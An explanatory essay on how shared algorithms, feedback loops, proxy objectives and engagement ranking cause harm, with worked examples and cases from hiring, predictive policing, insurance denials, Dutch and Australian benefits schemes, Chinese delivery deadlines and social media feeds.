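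Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were, so some of those every model rejected may have been poor candidates for all the jobs. They argue that something about centralised screening is responsible, because an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American firms found no more rejection by every employer than expected by chance. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make real employers agree.

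Pooling results across employers can also hide who is being rejected. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from Black people. That passes the usual American test, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as a warning sign. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of the applications that Black people submitted.

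Buying from different vendors may not help much if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models also made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three rival companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into their training data.

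Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested what this could mean for hiring. They asked ten openly available language models from ten providers to choose which of two invented candidates to interview, and varied the name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. The share of candidates whom every model excluded was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. Part of that rise reflects better judgement, because the further training made models respond more to skills and qualifications, and good judges often turn down the same weak candidates. But the further-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age.

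Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms leave more people out of work by sharing an algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people will be jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. When the best candidate takes a job, the next firm hires the runner-up, even if it uses the same ranking. A group can also miss out under 90 different algorithms without any of them ranking it last. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90.

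This is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it is weaker where the number of places isn't fixed. A lender that wrongly refuses a sound borrower doesn't have to lend to somebody else, and a public agency that wrongly flags one claimant for fraud doesn't clear another. In those settings, a shared error can increase the number of refusals a person faces without benefiting anyone else. Even in hiring, the same people could be jobless year after year while the total number of jobless people stays fixed.

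Shared rankings also affect the quality of decisions. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found in a model with many employers and applicants that a common algorithm leads employers to select less suitable people, under mild conditions on its errors, but gives more applicants their first choice of job. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The paper proves that sharing the algorithm can lower the overall quality of hires even when it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces.

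Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. Suppose this factor is 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm (made-up figures). The evaluators then put the best candidate on top 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

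| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm gives a firm a better hire whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have had if neither had adopted it. When the firms rank separately, the one that hires second reassesses the remaining candidates. With a shared algorithm, it gets the runner-up from the same list, including any mistake on that list. Each firm's switch also imposes an externality on its rival, which is worse off because a more accurate competitor is more likely to have already taken the best person.

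The loss in this example is only about half of one percent. It disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.6% of the time, because the gain in accuracy then outweighs the lack of a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem guarantees that some range of accuracy is harmful, but that range may be narrow. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent judgements contain more information than one. They suggest that a single algorithm combining many different algorithms could do at least as well, but they are unsure whether this is feasible.

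### Feedback loops: crime records come from where the patrols go

Sharing a model spreads a mistake across institutions, and a feedback loop can enlarge one inside a single institution, because the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software uses past records to estimate where crime will occur, and a police department uses the estimates to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find only in the places they visit.

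*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of past crime records. If the officer finds a crime, that area gains one record. The paper represents the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each area. Each day's draw picks the area to visit, and the ball is then put back, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

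Suppose that an officer who visits A finds a crime with probability 0.6 and one who visits B does so with probability 0.5, and that each area starts with 10 records. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to A 0.6/1.1 of the time, or about 55%. On an average day, however, A gains 0.6 times its current share of the records and B gains 0.5 times its own share. A's total therefore grows 1.2 times as fast as B's in percentage terms, which gives

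(records in A ÷ 10) = (records in B ÷ 10)^1.2

| Records in B | Records in A | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 158 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 39,811 | 80% |

Officers find more crime per visit in A, and those findings send them there more often, which produces still more findings. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share of patrols eventually reaches 100%, however small the difference in crime rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the area with the 11% rate. The formula describes average growth, so any single run will differ. It takes about 430 patrols to reach the 61% in the table and about 86,000 to reach 80%. Reaching 80% would take 236 years at one patrol a day, but less than two and a half years for a department with a hundred patrols a day.

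Early luck also affects how patrols are divided. If the two areas have identical crime rates and one past record each, every long-run split, from all patrols in A to all patrols in B, is equally likely. With more past records, the long-run split stays closer to the original one, whether or not that was accurate. The system can't detect that the areas are the same because it gets little information about the area it neglects.

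Calls from the public weaken the loop, since residents can report a crime when no officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example, A's share settles at about 57%, only slightly above the correct figure. If reports have a weight of one-tenth, the share settles at 71%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that the police mostly find for themselves, such as drug use, and much smaller for burglary, which victims usually report.

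Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated drug policing in a study published in 2016. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial predictive policing product, with police records from Oakland, California, and a synthetic population based on public health surveys of drug use. The simulated patrols repeatedly returned to the same predominantly Black neighbourhoods, although the surveys suggested drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

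Ensign and colleagues tested their own model on the same data. The Oakland area with the most records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the ratio was 87 to 1 in the records but only about 1.6 to 1 in estimated use. The correct split would send 61% of patrols to the first area, but when the model learned only from discovered crimes, it converged on sending 100% there.

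Ensign and colleagues' remedy changes the data and leaves the software alone. If the system sends officers to an area 80% of the time, the department gives the software only 20% of the crimes they discover there, and 80% of those they discover in the other area. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, A then gains 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 records a day and B gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The ratio is 1.2 to 1, which matches the ratio of their crime rates. An equivalent method keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, its predictions in a simulated year varied widely around the correct split.

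The remedy assumes that officers find crime at the rate it happens. If they search people more aggressively in A, so that equal crime produces rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the corrected system will still send 55% of patrols to A when it should send half. Kulynych and colleagues argue that even a perfectly proportional allocation may harm minority residents more, if encounters with the police are more dangerous for them. Proportional patrols may therefore be the wrong objective, which accurate data would not fix.

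Field evidence from Los Angeles points the other way. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, analysed a randomised trial in which officers followed an algorithm's predictions on some days and a human analyst's on others. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the result.

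The trial and the simulations are largely compatible. The trial concerned property crimes such as burglary and car theft, for which public reports should weaken the feedback loop, and it lasted only months, while drift may take years. It also compared the algorithm with analysts' own choices. If the analysts already relied on skewed records, the algorithm could match them and still be far from the true distribution of crime. The mathematics shows convincingly how a loop can run away, and the trial is some evidence that one product didn't make arrests more unequal than existing practice over a short period. Neither shows what happens over several years in a department that trains its algorithm on drug arrests.

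Loops like this can arise in any system whose data comes from the results of its own choices. A lender learns whether borrowers repay only if it gave them a loan, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hired them. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes hiring tools that are trained on data about past staff, exclude some groups, and so generate more biased data for the next version.

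### Adaptation: competing with people who suit the score

In the policing loop, the system distorts the records while crime stays the same. Predictions can also change what people do. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after people have responded to a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces.

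Suppose a bookshop would sell 100 copies of a novel without extra shelf space. It gives more space to books it expects to sell well, so every two copies it predicts lead to one extra sale. A forecast of 100 leads to 150 sales, a new forecast of 150 leads to 175, and forecasts and sales both settle at 200. The forecast is then exactly right, so an accuracy check would show no error. But the extra shelf space came from other books, whose authors had no say in the forecast.

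If each predicted copy brought in at least one extra sale, the forecasts would rise forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss function curves, and β how quickly its slope can change. Above that limit, retraining may never settle. They also show that a stable model can be worse than one chosen with people's reactions in mind, so an operator that retrains until the model stops changing may end up with a poor one.

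When places are limited, people who adapt to a system harm those who don't. Suppose 100 applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and compete for 50 places, so the cut-off is 51. Everyone with an even score then pays for coaching that adds 20 points and teaches nothing useful. The cut-off rises to 61. The people who scored 51, 53, 55, 57 and 59 lose their places to people who originally scored 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50, although nothing in their own applications has changed. If the others then buy coaching too, the original order returns and all 100 people have paid for it. Publishers who reshape their articles to suit a social media feed put the same kind of pressure on their competitors.

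Some adaptation is good. If the coaching taught the skills the score should measure, at least part of the money would buy something useful. The example assumes the worst case. The size of the harm depends on how easily people can raise the score without improving what it should measure.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes a large field experiment in Kenya in which people's rewards depended on how an algorithm scored their phone use. Participants changed their behaviour to suit the scoring rules, and rules designed to anticipate this led to better decisions than standard ones. The experiment didn't measure losses to competitors, which is the part of this route with the least direct evidence.

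### Interaction: several optimisers, one system

Harm can also arise when several optimisers act on the same thing and each treats the others as part of its environment. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes one version, accidental steering, in which several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, until what that agent had learned no longer holds. No agent would have caused the failure alone, so testing each one separately won't reveal it. AI agents that act on other people's systems could add many more participants of this kind.

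Road traffic is the oldest example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their hiring result to a traffic problem called Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. One route crosses a bridge and then follows a highway. The other follows a different highway and then goes through a tunnel. Each highway takes 45 minutes however busy it is, while the bridge and the tunnel each take one minute per 100 cars. Half the drivers choose each route, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

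A residential street also connects the end of the bridge to the start of the tunnel and takes 3 minutes to drive. Only people with a navigation app know about it. The first driver to use it takes about 20 + 3 + 20 = 43 minutes and saves 22 minutes. Travel times change as more people use the app.

| Drivers with the app | App users' journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) | Cars on the residential street |
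|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 70 | 65.75 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 63 | 75 | 69 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 83 | none | 83 | 4,000 |

With 1,000 users, the app saves each of them 12 minutes, so it looks excellent to anyone who measures only its users. Other drivers lose 5 minutes each, and the street has 1,000 more cars. When everybody has the app, every driver takes 18 minutes longer than before it existed. Each recommendation is still correct for the driver who gets it, and ignoring it wouldn't help, because the bridge and tunnel are so full that either original route would now take 85 minutes.

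The numbers are made up to produce this result, and real streets would slow down as they filled, which would discourage some drivers. Kulynych and colleagues say that heavy use of apps such as Waze can make congestion worse for all drivers. However, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (2016), by Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen, presents a model of Los Angeles in which some drivers follow an app and others know little about minor roads. In the model, as more drivers used apps, average travel time and total distance driven fell, but traffic increased in the towns beside the highways.

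Whether total travel time rises or falls depends on the road network and on how many people use the apps, so one city's result doesn't transfer to another. These results also come from models, and the counts from Leonia can't be used to check them because they lack a comparable baseline.

When the harms reach a town's streets, local officials can usually act only on the drivers. Leonia enforced its street restrictions with a $200 fine for drivers without a yellow tag hanging from the mirror, according to MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux*. That puts part of the burden on the town, which has to issue the tags and catch drivers without them.

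Pricing software can harm customers through a similar interaction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own long-run profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. With two sellers, prices still settled well above the competitive level, and profits typically rose by 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

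The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back. This pattern makes undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels deter their members from undercutting in the same way. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and their market was much more stable than most real ones. The effect was smaller with more sellers, but it didn't vanish.

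*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. They estimated that adoption raised average profit margins by about 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did.

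This comparison is persuasive because it tests the obvious alternative explanation, that the software merely helped stations predict demand. If that were so, a station with no competitors should have gained from it too. The increase also began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. The main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and can't tell from the prices exactly how it worked.

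In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Tenants had no part in choosing the software and may not have known it existed.

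The effect of pricing software on rents is uncertain. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* found that buildings using it responded faster to the market, charging more in booms and less in downturns, which could be an efficiency gain. But the prices fitted coordination between landlords better than independent competition, and the paper estimated the resulting mark-up at about $25 a month per apartment.

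In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. It would bar the company's software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, let RealPage train its models on private data only if it was at least 12 months old, and require a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine or admission of liability. Separately, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims. The RealPage terms address software that pools rivals' data, so they would not have stopped the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, which had no private data to share and learned to keep prices high just by watching each other's prices.

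## What did proxy objectives do in health care, public benefits and delivery work?

Most people never see the objective behind a decision that affects them, and researchers seldom do. The best-documented exception is a score that American hospitals use, because one research team obtained its inputs, objective and predictions, along with the patients' later health records. The evidence on insurance, benefits and food delivery comes mainly from lawsuits, official inquiries and journalists.

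### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to score patients for enrolment, assuming that the sickest will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The stated goal is to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the typical tool predicts how much each person's care will cost in the coming year.

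Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), examined one such tool using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

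The software received no information about race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have passed the tool. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension among Black patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

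This happened because spending depends on getting care as well as needing it. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to mistrust, discrimination, and barriers such as transport, work and childcare that affect poorer patients even when they have insurance. Predicting cost more accurately would leave the gap in place, so the fault lay in the objective rather than the software's accuracy.

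To estimate the size of the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on knowing how ill everyone turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on the same data and changed only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

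| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the objective switched from total cost to chronic conditions, the top group accounted for about a quarter less spending and about 40% more illness, and its Black share nearly doubled. Covering less of the spending is a loss to the extent that the hospital wants to save money rather than help sick people, and these programmes aim to do both.

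Like most of the industry, the manufacturer had chosen cost as its proxy. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted spending. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is a practical choice because the figures are in many data sets and need no cleaning.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing what the algorithm predicted from cost to an index of health and cost, with the same data and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper was published, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for a future release.

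The study measured whom the software passed over but did not track what happened to them afterwards. Some of the same researchers later worked with dozens of other health organisations, and their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes similar mismatches between labels and needs as widespread. Because the playbook draws on organisations that sought help, it doesn't show how common the problem is across all hospitals.

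### Predicted days of nursing care

The Washington Post identified Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, as the maker of the hospital score. An Optum subsidiary, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by the insurance critic Wendell Potter in HEALTH CARE un-covered. The tool's stated purpose is to help plan care, and its proxy is how long similar patients stayed in the past. If insurers cut some of those stays short, the predictions may be too short as well.

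Families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage for people on Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older Americans. One was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The plaintiffs say the plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that his records show the fractures and that the plan didn't cover the care he received after the denial, but it denies the central allegations.

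Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, the forecast would be self-fulfilling. If they applied it to the average across patients, staff would have much more room to depart from individual predictions.

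The best-known figure from the lawsuit is a "90% error rate", the alleged share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would be about two of every 1,000 denials. The reversals are weak evidence about the other 998, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate also doesn't show that patients agreed with the decisions, since many of them were old, ill and short of money.

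UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, said in a 2023 statement, reprinted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for families and care providers.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed claims of unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair practices, as Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) reported. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's own plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether anyone designed it to replace doctors, and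 what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The order let the company withhold the source code and underlying data. The magistrate judge expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

That order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

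The court's latest ruling, a procedural *Scheduling Order* (2026) on September 1, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) had asked to add the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The court has not certified a class, so the case formally concerns only the named patients. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky has also allowed part of a similar suit against Humana, another large insurer, to proceed.

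Official data from outside the lawsuit suggest a wider problem with denials. In June 2026, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). It covers requests for admission to nursing facilities, whereas the lawsuit is about when to end a stay. PALTmed, an association of nursing-home clinicians, reports the main figures in *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 companies denied 12% of requests. Patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, that is 120 denials, of which about 20 were reversed and 98 were never appealed.

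Potter gives a reversal rate of 97% for requests that naviHealth processed, but the overall rate was 95%, so the figures don't point to a problem specific to naviHealth, let alone its software. According to Patrick Connole, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of this care. Those variations might justify some initial denials, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the denials that patients challenged.

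### Childcare benefits and averaged incomes

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model to look for incorrect and fraudulent claims for childcare support. The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score, so its proxy for a wrongful claim was similarity to claims that officials had previously marked as wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the office sent the highest-scoring applications to an official for checking, without explaining what had raised their scores.

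One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but still held them for about 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

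A high score only started an investigation. The worst losses came when officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's support. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years exposing this. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

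Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The state later recognised roughly 40,000 and promised each at least €30,000. The model can't account for all of these cases, because many began with investigations of whole childcare agencies. Without the nationality indicator, officials would still have demanded the money back under the same rule.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without machine learning. From 2016 to 2019 it took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a likely debt. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed unemployment benefit and correctly reported no income for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit. The government raised debts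 of about A$1.7 billion against more than 430,000 people and left them to disprove the debts. It continued despite internal legal advice that the method was doubtful. A court-approved settlement in 2021 required refunds, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt's method was much simpler than the Dutch model, but in both countries officials presumed guilt and demanded money before checking whether people owed it.

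### Delivery deadlines in China

When a customer orders food, the arrival time they see is also the rider's deadline. Meituan and Ele.me, for years China's two largest delivery platforms, have estimated it partly from earlier deliveries. Their stated goal is fast, reliable service, and they use on-time arrival as a proxy for a rider's good work. A rider who runs a red light arrives sooner, the quicker trip enters the data, and later riders get less time. In a hypothetical case, the deadline starts at 40 minutes, which is how long the trip takes at legal speeds. Riders take 5% less time than each deadline allows, to be safe, and the platform then resets the deadline to their average. Although nobody ordered riders to break the law, the deadline falls to about 29 minutes after six resets.

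*Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020, made the problem widely known. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders described directions that sent them against the traffic, and late deliveries lowered their pay and ratings.

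The harm also extends to people who ordered nothing. Police in Shanghai counted 325 accidents involving couriers and food riders in the first half of 2019, which killed five people and injured 324. It is unclear how much the deadlines contributed, because the number of riders was growing quickly and riders paid per delivery would have reason to hurry even if a human dispatcher set generous times.

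Within a day of the article, Ele.me announced a button that let customers grant a rider five or ten extra minutes. Critics complained that this made customers responsible for a deadline the company had set. Meituan promised eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to assess riders against moderate targets instead of using the "strictest algorithm". That September, Meituan said it calculated four delivery-time estimates for each order and gave riders the longest. Using the longest estimate weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it if some of the estimates still come from riders' past speeds.

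Regulators returned to riders' deadlines in November 2024 as part of a campaign on platform algorithms. Meituan then promised to phase out pay deductions for lateness by the end of 2025 and moved towards a points system. Riders who lose points may still lose income if points affect their bonuses or how many orders they receive. In January 2026, China's competition authorities opened an inquiry into the delivery platforms' price war. That is a different problem from riders' deadlines, but companies competing for customers also have a reason to promise fast delivery.

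### The case against deciding by prediction

Better targets would have helped in several of these cases, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think the problem is more fundamental. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that it is illegitimate unless its developers can show that it isn't harmful. At present, they say, civil society has to prove harm.

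The hospital score is a clear example of what Wang and colleagues criticise, and nH Predict is another if the plaintiffs are right about how UnitedHealth used it. Robodebt falls outside their definition because it did not learn from data. Delivery estimates are about trips rather than people's futures, much like the arrival times in a navigation app, which Wang and colleagues exclude. The Dutch model is a borderline case because it judged whether a claim was already wrong.

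They raise seven objections. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the outcome a model predicts may not be the one people care about. The people a model is used on may differ from those in its training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, and technical adjustments can't remove differences in accuracy between groups. Giving people a meaningful way to contest decisions uses up the savings that made automation attractive, and people change their behaviour to suit the score.

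The hospital score illustrates the first objection. Obermeyer and colleagues note that which patients will gain most from extra nursing is a question about cause and effect, but hospitals instead predict who will need the most care. Someone with advanced, untreatable illness may have enormous needs that a nurse's phone calls can't reduce. Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of cost doesn't solve this problem.

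Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems for close study. They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each system. This sample can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail, because they selected prominent systems and drew the objections from past controversies. Their claim that redesign can't easily overcome the objections is too strong for the second objection, because a new label removed 84% of the measured bias in the manufacturer's test.

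The strongest reply is that the human decisions a model replaces may be worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and often rests on unstated goals. Fixed rules have problems too, because officials rarely test whether they work. Obermeyer says in Scientific American that "humans are biased, too" and that health care has too many variables for people to manage alone.

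In his team's data, doctors had the final say over most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic illness would have produced 29.2%. But the original score had prompted the doctors, so these figures don't show whom they would have chosen without it.

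Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas a person can work out by hand are an alternative to both complex models and unaided human judgment. These formulas do about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks, and people can inspect and dispute them. But simplicity didn't protect people in Australia, where officials kept using a formula whose arithmetic anyone could have checked.

It seems right to ask developers for evidence before they deploy such a system, but the evidence should compare the system with whatever would otherwise make the decision. An insurer could have doctors decide a random share of cases without seeing the predicted length of stay, then compare those patients' recovery and readmissions with those of the other patients. That would also show how much the prediction influences doctors who are supposedly free to ignore it, which is close to the question the Minnesota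 court has yet to answer.

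## What did ranking for engagement do to users and to everyone else?

Ranking clearly changes what people see on social media, but its measured effects on what they think are much smaller. The evidence includes leaked documents and large randomised trials on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). In these trials, researchers reordered the posts shown to a random group of volunteers and compared them a few weeks later with people whose feeds were left alone. Almost none of the trials could detect harm to people who don't use the platforms.

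### From predicted clicks to a ranking

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. A model estimates the probability of each action for each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the operator sets, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A calm post has a 10% chance of getting a like from a particular user and a 1% chance of getting a reply. A provoking post has a 4% chance of getting a like and a 3% chance of getting a reply.

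Calm post: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20

Provoking post: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34

The formula ranks the provoking post first, although the user is more likely to respond to the calm one. The two would tie if a reply counted as much as three likes, and with any higher weight on replies the provoking post ranks first. Better predictions wouldn't change the order, because the model's predictions for both posts are already correct in this example. The formula also gives a reply that thanks the author the same weight as one that insults them.

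Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, but it had to publish the weights it gave each kind of engagement separately. The weights weren't in the code because engineers adjust them often and store them elsewhere, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply then had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply.

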